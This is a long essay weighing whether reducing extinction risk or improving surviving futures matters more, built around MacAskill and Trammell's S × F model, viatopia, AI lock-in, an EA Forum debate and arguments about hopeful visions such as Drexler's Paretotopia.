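The second term is roughly zero by definition. But getting past 2100 does not guarantee a long future. Let L be the probability that humanity then also survives the later centuries, for something like a billion years, and let F be the expected value of the future if it survives both periods. A humanity that dies out in 2400 has realised almost none of the value of a billion years, so that case drops out too, leaving

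EV ≈ S × L × F.

MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change L. L then scales the value of every option equally and can't affect which is best, so they leave it out, which gives EV ≈ S × F.

MacAskill illustrates the model with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which are close to his own estimates. The future is then worth 0.08. Removing all risk would raise S to 1 and the value to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise F to 1 and the value to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to just 0.125 would add as much value as removing all the risk.

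Other estimates give very different ratios:

| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from raising F to 1 | Ratio of these gains | Ratio for one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 | 99 |

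MacAskill and Trammell consider every row except the first reasonable, and they put the ratio of the gains at around 100. The first row is for pessimists. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance that superintelligence wipes out life on Earth this century at about 90% unless governments stop its development. On that estimate, survival has the greater scale whenever F is above 0.1.

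The last two columns make different comparisons. The ratio of the full gains compares the sizes of two problems, not two results a funder could achieve, because nobody can remove all risk or perfect the future. A gain of one percentage point is closer to what a project might achieve, and by that measure the advantage of Flourishing is much smaller. But a point of F may be harder or easier to gain than a point of S, and the model doesn't account for this.

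Averaging the ratios can also mislead people who are unsure which row is right. Someone who gives equal weight to the third and last rows might average their ratios, 36 and 9,801, and conclude that Flourishing has about 4,900 times the scale of Surviving. Averaging the gains themselves gives 0.85 for Flourishing and about 0.01 for Surviving, a ratio of 85. The last row's ratio is so large mainly because there is almost no risk left to remove.

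### Worlds that need rescuing

The calculation so far assumes that a world saved from catastrophe is as promising as any other. Trammell argued in 2018 that it probably isn't, because a world that nearly destroys itself is likely to be badly run in other ways.

He and MacAskill give an example with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. F still averages 10% and the risk 20%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that they are in the badly run world is 38/(38 + 2), or 95%, because catastrophes are 19 times as common there. The expected value of the future they saved is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% they would have assumed.

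In this example, removing all risk in both worlds would add only 0.0038 to expected value, compared with 0.02 in the simple model. Half of the 0.0038 comes from the well-run world, even though the risk there is small. Preventing a catastrophe is still very valuable if the threat is unrelated to bad government, as with an asteroid.

The correlation could also run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell consider the possibility that a given amount of computing power can support far more intelligence than current methods achieve. AI would then become dangerous faster, but the same computing power could also produce more value, so worlds saved from AI takeover would be worth more than average. They think this effect is weaker than the first but admit this is debatable.

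Human extinction may also be a smaller loss than it seems if another civilisation would take our place. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that other animals would eventually develop a civilisation if Homo sapiens alone died out. They give about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. Aliens also reduce F, because some of what humanity achieves would have happened anyway. Suppose that aliens would use half of the resources that humanity would otherwise have used, that the two would split these if they met, and that both would use them equally well. An F of 10% then falls to about 7.7%, because the same amount is subtracted from the value of both the expected future and the best feasible one, and that amount is a larger share of the expected future's value.

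### Why a surviving future might fall short

The model's conclusion depends on F being low. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse define a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and they compare reaching it to sailing to an uninhabited island. The island may be large and close, as it would be if many different societies counted as near-best. The ship may navigate well, as it would if most people came to understand and want what is good. Or some of the crew may find the island in smaller boats, as they would if only a few people came to understand and want what is good and traded with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many different societies would count as near-best.

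One argument that survival is not enough is that the value of a future may be the product of many factors. A society has to use most of the available resources, use them for the right things, treat every kind of being well, and so on, and a bad failure in any of these could eliminate most of the value. A future that scores 80% on each of ten factors would have about 11% of the maximum value, and one that scores 100% on nine but 10% on the last would have 10%.

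If the factors are added instead, the second of these futures is worth 91% of the maximum, so how the factors combine matters as much as their scores. Multiplying makes sense for some pairs, such as the number of beings and how well each one lives, but less sense for others. If people are free and happy but mistreat digital minds (conscious AI systems), the mistreatment doesn't make the people any less happy. It might still outweigh their happiness, but then the total would be negative, and multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can't give a negative total.

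This argument can also push F only so low. With 31 factors at 80% each, a future is worth less than 0.1% of the best one, so it does not count as survival under the supplement's definition. A long enough list of factors would therefore lower S rather than F, and most work on better futures would count as work on Surviving.

If humanity survives but falls short of the best futures, the failure may be hard to notice. According to Forethought, people tend to picture utopia as their own society without its worst flaws and with plenty of what they already want. MacAskill thinks the improvement from today's world to that utopia could be very small compared with the improvement from that utopia to the best feasible futures.

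### What it means to be worth a tenth

Giving a future a value of 0.1 means that having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Without this definition, multiplying values by probabilities would make no sense. No one could use a ranking of futures alone to decide how much risk to accept for an improvement.

MacAskill himself finds some of the gambles hard to accept. In the symposium he described a "Common-sense Eutopia", a large and very happy society that never leaves the solar system. If value grows in proportion to size, one should give up this society for a one in 10²² chance of a civilisation that uses every star within reach, and extinction otherwise. He called that "wild", and also thought it problematic to give up the society for a 10% chance of a society 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction.

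Anyone who refuses the second gamble thinks Common-sense Eutopia is worth more than a tenth as much as a society 20 times its size. If they feel the same way about larger gains, and expect survival to lead to something like Common-sense Eutopia, they should think F is higher than 0.1. But if value is proportional to size, a wonderful civilisation that never leaves the solar system is within 0.1 percentage points of zero and counts as an existential catastrophe, which is an odd result. MacAskill told the symposium that the alternatives, on which each extra person adds less value than the last, also have serious problems, and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

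### Futures worse than nothing

MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive, so that raising S does good, but a small chance of a very bad future could make F negative. Suppose that nine in ten surviving futures are worth 0.2 and the tenth contains as much suffering as the best feasible future contains happiness. If suffering and happiness count equally, F is 0.18 − 0.1, or 0.08. But MacAskill estimates in a footnote to *Better Futures* that, given moral uncertainty, suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. With a weight of 4, F is 0.18 − 0.4, or −0.22, and preventing extinction makes things worse on average. At that weight, even a chance of about 5% that a surviving future is this bad would make F negative.

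In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explains that the series leaves out futures with vast suffering to keep the argument focused, not because they are unlikely or unimportant. Preventing them also counts as work on Flourishing, so including them would strengthen the case against concentrating on survival alone. But the work would be different, since people who fear vast suffering have less reason to help humanity settle the galaxy quickly or increase its power.

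MacAskill suspects that improving good futures is usually a higher priority than preventing terrible ones. He expects people to miss opportunities more often than they create horrors, and many researchers who tried to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to do it. The second reason is awkward for him because critics say much the same about his own proposal.

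### Who is already working on it

A large problem can still be a poor use of effort if enough people are already working on it. MacAskill expects survival to attract more help over time, because most people don't want to die. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. At that rate, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion in total to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. MacAskill doesn't expect anyone to spend this much, but he thinks there is a large hidden demand for reducing such risks, which will emerge as the dangers become more obvious. He sees no similar demand for making good use of other solar systems.

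Two participants in the symposium disputed the figure. Christopher Clay thought it reflected a government's wish to avoid blame more than public feeling, and Toby Tremlett, the organiser, thought officials had designed it for much smaller trade-offs. They are probably right that the dollar amount means little, but the claim that people care more about staying alive than about distant galaxies doesn't depend on it.

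*The case for trying to make good futures better* estimates that around ten people work specifically on near-best futures. That count excludes almost everyone who does related work for other reasons. One Effective Altruism Forum user pointed out that nearly all political movements want to steer humanity in a better direction. The philosopher Derek Shiller replied that most of them assume the world will go on working as it has for the past 50 years, and that few people have thought about how to live with AI that transforms it.

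MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable. These two factors would roughly cancel, leaving the difference in scale, which they put at about 100 times. Yet they conclude only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark" of priority. The cautious conclusion is better because all three numbers are guesses, and each could easily be off by a factor of ten.

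### A waystation instead of a destination

If F is low because nobody knows what the best futures are like, it would be a mistake to choose one now and build it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes an intermediate goal he calls "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Society could pursue this goal without knowing which future is best, just as teenagers who don't know what to do with their lives can still see that a good education will keep their options open.

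MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which has a bad record, and with what the futurist Kevin Kelly called "protopianism", solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He doubts that protopianism would work if superintelligence arrived and brought many huge problems at once. People would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer, and people in the habit of fixing whatever is most urgent might favour quick gains.

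MacAskill provisionally describes viatopia using an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who called things that rational people want, whatever else they want, "primary goods". For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and organising debate so that better arguments win over time. One form viatopia might take is the "long reflection", a period of safety in which humanity works out what is good before doing anything irreversible.

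Viatopia includes low risk, so the proposal covers most of what people who put survival first want. MacAskill wants a wide variety of futures to stay possible, but he also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. These aims are in tension because someone would have to decide which arrangements to protect, and those who lose that argument may see the result as one more permanent regime.

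### Whether anyone can steer

MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that work on Flourishing may not be tractable. Some of the obstacles are political. A company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research on its own, but the rights of AI systems and the division of space need laws, often international ones. People may also oppose the right policy out of self-interest, for example if AI systems deserve rights that would make them less profitable. And the work may take too long, since AI safety needed many years to develop as a field. MacAskill and Trammell think work on Flourishing looks comparatively better if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, is at least three years away.

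In reply they argue that tractability varies less than one might expect. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves a tenth of it. If another problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves a hundredth, so solving a tenth takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be nearly solved after one doubling. Few problems are likely to be at either extreme. But MacAskill is most persuaded by the history of AI safety. Ten years earlier there was almost nowhere to work on it or donate to, and he was very sceptical, but research and new organisations changed that.

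The calculation about doublings assumes that more effort at least pushes in the right direction. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, denies that we can know this about the far future. In *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025), he argues that we know the likely sources of existential risk and have some ways to reduce them, if only by not building dangerous technologies. The futures in which humanity survives are far more varied, and they depend on how technology and morality develop over centuries. Most attempts to improve them would help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and nobody knows how likely each future is. History is of little help, because nobody has steered a civilisation for thousands of years.

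Nick Laing, who broadly agreed with Manheim, listed deliberate improvements to the future, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and the ban on poison gas. He thought these efforts had mostly succeeded by winning a concrete change in their own time. The cases show that moral improvements can last for generations and that people can see the right direction at the time. They don't show that such changes last for a million years, and they may be better evidence about ordinary reform than about preparing for superintelligence.

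Manheim's contrast also makes existential risk look better understood than it is. The forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed to the paper Manheim had cited on the causes of extinction. Its abstract stresses "deep uncertainty" because events so extreme have been very rare or have never happened. Work to reduce risk can backfire too, but it has a clear target, and people with very different values can agree that lower risk is better.

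### What could make a difference last

Even a change in the right direction might fade, which is also one defence of Maxipok. In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked MacAskill whether the case for better futures therefore depends on some event locking in values or institutions fairly soon.

MacAskill largely accepted this and said that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. The effects of work on extinction risk also need to last. If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would last five more centuries on average, and surviving this one would not secure a billion-year future. Mogensen noted that the case for longtermism may depend heavily on the present being an unusually dangerous period that gives way to a safe one.

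AGI is one way lock-in might happen. Institutions run by people change because their members die and new ones interpret the rules differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI would remove these causes of change. It could store a detailed specification of almost any set of values without error, and AGI-based institutions could pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

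In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill also lists other events that could have lasting effects: a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people gaining the ability to make permanent changes to their own minds. An immortal dictator would have no successor to reverse their policies. MacAskill thinks defenders may have the advantage over attackers in space, in which case whoever settles a star system first could keep it indefinitely. He isn't confident that any of these events will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

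Most effects of today's work would be less direct. MacAskill compares them to billiards, where one ball moves another. If AI systems have some legal protection when a constitution for a world with AGI is written, its drafters may extend that protection to digital minds, who could make up most of the future population. If not, the constitution could exclude them permanently. Early rules on asteroid mining might likewise become precedents for dividing up the stars.

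Lock-in would keep effects from fading, but it doesn't resolve Manheim's worry about whether those effects would be good or bad. It makes mistakes worse, because they would also become permanent. A space treaty signed now could prevent a land grab, or it could get in the way of a better treaty that people might write later with the help of advanced AI. Immortal rulers might be more dangerous than mortal ones, or they might learn more from experience. To answer Manheim, MacAskill needs changes that people have good reason to expect will be improvements. The best candidates delay permanent decisions or leave them open to correction.

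Tyler John, an AI researcher, answered Manheim more directly, arguing that if people can build powerful AI agents with stable and well-understood goals, whoever chooses the goals can predictably shape the future. Manheim replied that building such agents is the problem of AI alignment, which most people would see as closer to preventing existential risk. He added that powerful agents with simple goals would almost certainly be disastrous.

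John also described such attempts as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this a cynical simplification. Another forum user, Ozzie Gooen, worried that capturing 5% more of the universe for utilitarian aims leaves 5% less for everyone else. Viatopia is partly a response to this problem, since it favours processes that many groups could accept, rather than the victory of one group's values.

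### What people could do now

Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists six priorities beyond the risks of AI takeover and engineered pandemics: preventing autocracy after AGI, governing the projects that build superintelligence, governing deep space, deciding what values and character AI should have, developing AI rights, and improving AI for reasoning and coordination.

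Some of the most specific proposals concern space. A country or company that seized resources in the solar system could collect perhaps a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth from the sun, and so outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement, and restricting resource grabs beyond Earth. MacAskill and Trammell think such limits might be possible because so few people have a stake in the issue yet. A reader in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objected that progress on space governance has so far been very difficult.

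The aim of work on AI values is to choose goals for AI that would lead to a good future even if humans lost control, and towards viatopia if they kept it. AI companies already have to decide what values to give their models, so researchers can work on an early version of the problem now, much as alignment researchers study today's systems to prepare for superintelligence.

Four of these six areas of work also reduce existential risk. Better governance of superintelligence projects would make both accidents and coups less likely. Better tools for reasoning and coordination could help governments with any kind of threat. A permanent autocracy would be an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition, and well-chosen AI values would limit the damage if control failed. Space governance might also prevent one power from becoming permanently dominant, but it does little to reduce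 the risk of extinction this century. AI rights are the clearest example of work that has to be justified mainly by how it improves futures in which humanity survives.

The overlap exists because some problems threaten both survival and the quality of the future. Dan Keys, a forum user, compared them to a car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it could kill you and because it could make the rest of your life worse. The ratio in the S × F model hardly matters to people working on these shared problems, but it does matter to those deciding whether to fund AI rights or pandemic defences, where tractability is most uncertain.

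### The debate week

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a vote from 17 to 23 March 2025 on whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive" (Tremlett, 2025, *Announcing*). Each voter placed an avatar on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement that preventing extinction should come first.

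The wrap-up post, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture, with no count or average in the text. The voters' reasons are in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), which drew 175 comments. Many voters favoured work on extinction because they thought it more tractable. One of them, Buck, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett doubted that the available projects would work and was uneasy about shaping the future in ways later generations might regret. On the other side, some voters expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, and others thought that survival would attract enough help anyway.

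The definition of extinction made the votes hard to compare, because two people with the same priorities could have voted on opposite sides. "Our" meant intelligent life from Earth, including AI, so it might not count as extinction if AI killed all humans but survived. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century. MacAskill put the chance of reaching a point of no return for it at perhaps 1% to 5%. He warned that under this definition most AI safety work would fall on the "value of futures" side, and that few people who understood the statement would agree with it. Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the statement for roughly this reason, although he considered existential risk from AI the most important problem. William Kiely ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly.

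The thread also displayed each commenter's first and latest vote, but on the first day a bug changed everyone's record whenever anyone moved their vote. It showed one user, Bella, going from 29% to 14% agreement when she hadn't changed her mind. The programmers fixed the bug within hours. Some people did report real changes. Cameron Holmes moved slightly towards the extinction side after an exchange with Colbourn about whether humans who lose control to AI would eventually die out, and Dylan Richardson became less sure after realising he had misread the question.

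Even a reliable count would have covered only forum users who chose to take part and could see how others were voting. Colbourn suggested asking voters to estimate extinction risk, because he thought many who disagreed with the statement would switch sides if they shared his estimate. That would have separated disagreements about facts from disagreements about values.

jackva, another forum user, objected to holding the debate in public at all. Few projects clearly serve one aim and not the other, he or she argued, so settling the question would change little. Meanwhile, most people who try to do good would find it strange to weigh human extinction against missed opportunities, and the movement could lose allies it needed for preventing catastrophes.

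## The case that hopeful visions strengthen support for long-term policy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is known for warning about AI. But in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), he describes at length how AI could improve health, reduce poverty and strengthen democracy, because "fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough". He thinks people also need something to fight for, an outcome so good for everyone that they would "rise above their squabbles" to reach it. The philosopher SJ Beard, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Existential Hope* (Beard, 2025) that our future depends on escaping a sense of individual powerlessness and discovering shared hopes. Allison Duettmann makes a similar claim in Quartz about the motivating power of optimistic visions.

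This position combines four causal claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false. The first is that hope keeps people working on a problem after fear has worn them out. The second is that a shared picture of a good outcome lets groups with different fears cooperate. The third is that stating a goal shows which protections people need to reach it. The fourth is that the promise of large gains gives rivals a reason to accept restraint.

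Amodei doesn't want hope to replace warnings, and he gives four reasons why Anthropic talks mostly about risks. First, market forces will bring many of AI's benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. Second, AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI. Third, some public figures talk about AI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, which he considers dangerous. Fourth, visions full of uploaded minds and space travel put most people off. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a long essay about the dangers, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel.

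Beard's hope is also more modest than the phrase suggests. In the abstract of a talk for CSER, Beard uses "existential hope" for the possibility that humanity can foresee its own destruction and shape its future to avoid it, which is closer to reducing existential risk than to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's chance of a far better future. Cherry (2025), in a Church Times book review, distinguishes this hope from optimism and explains that it grows out of the courage to face problems, the curiosity to understand them and the compassion to work with others. One of Beard's chapters is titled "Utopia is a Dangerous Place". In the Foresight Institute interview *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, Beard discusses why it may be safer to improve the world one generation at a time than to aim for a "happy ever after".

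The Foresight Institute has built a programme around hopeful visions. On its *Existential Hope* page, the institute complains that much of today's attention goes to threats, and says the programme aims to "empower coordination towards flourishing futures". The programme supports seven fellows a year, who have included MacAskill's colleague Fin Moorhouse, and runs a podcast in which experts describe a good future and how their work contributes to it. The institute says the programme's newsletter has over 17,000 subscribers. That shows there is an audience for hopeful visions, but the figure doesn't measure what subscribers do afterwards.

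### Staying power

Some evidence suggests that work on catastrophes wears people out. In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, ClearerThinking.org founder Spencer Greenberg described his team's survey of people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Among respondents, 59% had some experience of burnout, 54% felt anxiety or worry around their work, 52% said psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical disorder.

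These numbers are high, but they don't show that fear is the cause. People who never think about extinction could give similar answers because of long hours and insecure jobs, and Greenberg gives no figures for a comparison group. Two of the most common complaints, trouble switching off after work (68%) and imposter syndrome (60%), exist in many professions. The survey also missed anyone who had already left. It didn't compare hopeful people with fearful ones, so it provides little evidence about hope.

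Greenberg does explain why fear should fail in the long run. As his interviewer, Rodriguez (2026), summarises his argument, fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action but harms their health and judgement if it lasts for months or years. Greenberg concedes that people who drive themselves with guilt and harsh self-criticism often get results, but suffer psychologically. If he is right, fear might be good enough to get an emergency law through parliament but much worse for keeping a pandemic defence agency staffed for 30 years.

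It's less clear that people need a vision of a wonderful future to keep going. Some respondents reported that their anxiety fell when they began concrete work. Rodriguez copes by concentrating on the possible worlds in which her help would make a difference. Both examples, like Beard's escape from powerlessness, involve efficacy, the belief that one's own actions or those of society can make a difference. A biologist could gain that belief by building a better virus detector, without picturing a utopia. Learning about the dangers can be exciting too. Rodriguez remembers a "high" when she first took existential risk seriously, because she had found something important that few people were working on.

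A good test of this claim would follow people for years, because an experiment that measures attitudes a few minutes after a message can't settle it. An organisation could give all its new volunteers the same warnings about a danger, and give a randomly chosen half an account of what success would bring as well. If more of that half were still working two years later, that would support the claim. If both groups left at the same rate, or the hopeful volunteers left sooner because they expected things to work out, the claim would be wrong, at least for volunteers.

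### Cooperation between groups with different fears

One person fears that AI will take their job, another that terrorists will use it to make a virus, and a third that a government will use it to spy on everyone. They may disagree about which danger to deal with first, but all three might want a world in which AI cures diseases and ordinary people keep their freedom. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler (2018), an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, said he would like policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off. Foresight Institute's *Podcasts* page lists an episode with Taylor Dee Hawkins on why people agree more about the future than about the present.

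Foresight's free online course, *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*, tries to bring such groups in. Worldbuilding means describing an imagined society in detail. In announcing the course, elte said that it probably wouldn't break new ground for people who already worry about AI, but that it was for newcomers, especially those outside technical fields, and would get more people to engage with AI governance and alignment. The guest lecturers include Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who covers the leading AI companies, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who covers existential risk. The hopeful exercise is therefore partly a way to introduce newcomers to the dangers of AI. Asking students before and after the course which policies they support would be an easy way to test whether it works.

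People agree most easily on a shared vision when it is vague. Hardly anyone opposes health or freedom, but people start to disagree when someone asks who should pay or give something up. Amodei's account of recent politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) also suggests that a shared danger can bring people to agree. He writes that policymakers have become unusually open to action, and he credits clear evidence of AI's risks, early experience of the wealth and disruption it could bring, and a public backlash against unregulated AI. He hopes for a broad nonpartisan coalition and expects recognition of the challenges to drive it. He also rejects the AI industry's idea that its problem is poor marketing, because he thinks people worry about AI for good reason.

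Amodei is one observer with a stake in the outcome, so this is weak evidence. A better test would have several panels draft a law, each made up of people who don't normally cooperate, such as trade unionists, defence officials and AI safety researchers. Half the panels would start by agreeing on a future they all want, and the other half by agreeing on a list of dangers. If the claim is right, the first half should agree on more measures, and on more specific ones. If their agreement broke down as soon as they discussed costs and penalties, the shared vision would have achieved very little.

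### From a goal to a list of protections

People who start from the future they want can work backwards to what would have to go right, while a long list of threats may not show which ones matter most. Beard expects a focus on hope to draw attention to "what actually needs to change". According to its podcast notes, Foresight Institute collects scenarios both to get more people to commit to a better future and to begin mapping the challenges on the way to it. MacAskill worked backwards in much the same way to arrive at his conditions for viatopia.

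Foresight's early scenarios included few protections against existential risks. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) describes a one-day workshop in San Francisco where participants created six scenarios. In "Flying Cows", people ride flying electric bicycles over the countryside, powered by unlimited clean energy. The summary mentions climate change and corporate control of AI as "massive challenges" that humanity had to overcome, but not how it did so. "Epistemic Revolution", in which AI greatly speeds up learning, includes a warning about concentrated power over AI. "Good Singularity" comes closest to a plan, with a universal basic income and signs of progress to look for after ten years, such as fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress. It also describes existential risks as "minimized", without saying how. None of the six summaries explains how anyone would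 stop an engineered pandemic or keep control of a very powerful AI system, although participants had only one day to develop the scenarios.

A later Foresight project, *AI Pathways*, is more useful. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two long scenarios after interviewing experts, including Owen Cotton-Barratt and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Foresight Institute says each scenario includes a timeline, the conditions that would make it possible, and its trade-offs. In the "Tool AI" scenario, society gets many of the benefits expected from AGI by using powerful systems with limited ability to act on their own. In the "d/acc" scenario (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), people speed up technology from the bottom up and emphasise defence.

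The Tool AI scenario shows how a hopeful goal can help policymakers identify a safeguard. Society would lose little by restricting more independent AI systems if tool-like ones could find most of the cures people hope for, but much more if only independent systems could find them. Restricting those systems would require a way to measure how independently a system can act and a way to enforce a limit. From a list of threats, policymakers could learn that independent AI is dangerous, but not what they would give up by restricting it. Foresight also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions about milestones in each scenario, so outsiders can judge how likely the steps are.

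Researchers could test whether starting from a goal helps by asking some teams to plan backwards from a good future and others to plan from a list of threats, then having independent experts score the proposals without knowing which method produced them. The claim would fail if the goal-based teams proposed the same protections as the others, or overlooked dangers that their visions of the future left out. The second result is a real possibility, because a description of a pleasant society would not remind its designers of asteroids or new viruses, and either can ruin any future.

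### A secure share or a gamble on everything

The most detailed argument is for the claim that future gains could restrain rivals. Drexler's word "Paretotopian" comes from the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian future is one that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. Drexler restated the argument in 2024, in an article also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. When two countries divide a fixed stock of resources, whatever one gains the other loses. He argues that they have much less reason to fight if AI is about to multiply the stock. He assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same, whether it starts from $100,000 or $100 million.

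Suppose two rivals each have 50 units of resources. They can agree to split the future total equally, or one can try to take everything. If the attempt fails, the attacker ends up with 25 units, because the war has ruined it and it gets none of the growth. The growth rates in this table are Drexler's, but the results of the fight are invented. The figures in brackets give each outcome's value in doublings of the original 50 units.

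| Future total | Secure half | Attacker wins everything | Attacker loses | Chance of winning needed to justify attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no growth) | 50 (0) | 100 (+1) | 25 (−1) | 50% |
| 150 (50% growth) | 75 (+0.6) | 150 (+1.6) | 25 (−1) | 61% |
| 100,000 (thousandfold growth) | 50,000 (+10) | 100,000 (+11) | 25 (−1) | 92% |

In the bottom row, if the chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 11p − (1 − p), or 12p − 1, doublings. A secure half is worth 10 doublings, so the gamble is better only if p is above 11/12, or about 92%. With no growth, anyone with better than even odds should attack.

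Winning everything is worth one doubling more than a secure half however much the total grows, so growth doesn't make greed less rewarding. It does make losing worse, because the loser misses out on ten doublings. If the winner got nine tenths of the enlarged total and the loser still got one tenth, an attacker would need a 73% chance of winning to match the value of a secure half, no matter how much the total grew. Drexler's argument therefore works only if fighting puts the growth at risk. He thinks it does, and mentions global destruction as a possible result. He also admits in a footnote that a logarithmic scale doesn't make the second doubling of an enormous fortune worth less than the first doubling of an ordinary income. He says most people would still care more about doubling the ordinary income, and his argument partly relies on this.

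The argument also assumes that the value of resources grows logarithmically. If each additional unit were worth the same, an attacker in the bottom row would need only a 50% chance of winning. A ruler who wants as many star systems as possible might value resources this way. Drexler accepts that rivalry over status limits the argument and that some people's desire for power over others remains a problem.

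Leaders also have to see the growth coming. At the world's usual rate of about 3.5% a year, a thousandfold increase takes roughly 200 years, too long to affect any present decision. Drexler expects the prospect of growth to start affecting decisions once AI is clearly about to cause explosive growth. In the 2018 talk he recommended preparing for that moment with scenario plans and draft agreements, worked out through unofficial diplomacy, so that each government would know what to do and know that the others did too.

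The biggest assumption is in the word "secure", because a country that agrees to share might find that its rival cheats and leaves it with 25 units. If the country has even odds of winning a fight, then with no growth it should agree only if it is certain that the rival will keep its word. With 50% growth it has to be about 82% sure, and with thousandfold growth only 55% sure. Large gains reduce the trust that a deal requires, which supports Drexler's argument. But a country that leads in AI and gives itself an 80% chance of winning would still have to be 87% sure that its rival will keep its word.

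Drexler hopes that technology can supply this assurance. If countries could build military systems that defend well but can't attack, they could protect themselves without frightening each other into an arms race. The 2024 article states that one side's resources need not threaten the other's security, but it gives no argument for this and calls for more research. Until someone shows how to provide the assurance, the example only describes what rivals would want if they could trust each other.

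Amodei proposed a tougher bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear military lead in AI, then share the benefits with any country that supported its strategy. Eventually, even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to stop competing. In the example, the military lead lowers an adversary's chance of winning, so the adversary needs less trust in the coalition to accept the bargain. But the adversary would also have little power to make the coalition keep its promises afterwards.

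By January 2026 Amodei was more doubtful about restraint. He wrote that he didn't see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, given its economic and military value and the lack of any real way to enforce a halt. He preferred to slow them down by denying them chips, which doesn't require their agreement. He also called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it hard to restrain at all. The gains that make a secure share attractive also make countries want to win the race.

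If Drexler is right, governments should become more willing to accept limits as they come to expect enormous growth. His argument would gain strong support if a government that had refused inspections of its AI projects agreed to them in return for a share of the benefits. Governments that kept racing, despite expecting such growth and having a credible offer of a share, would be evidence against it. Amodei's pessimism doesn't yet refute the argument, because he describes a world in which nobody could enforce such an offer.

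### Safety policy and faster development

Hope that keeps safety researchers at work could equally sustain people who want to build AI as fast as possible, and a shared vision could unite either group. Both effects could therefore help whichever cause the vision serves. Foresight Institute's programme supports both causes. Its Tool AI scenario supports limits on independent systems, while its podcast, *The Existential Hope Podcast*, promises to map "the breakthroughs needed" to reach good futures, which is an argument for faster research. The d/acc scenario is an attempt to combine these aims by speeding up defensive technologies.

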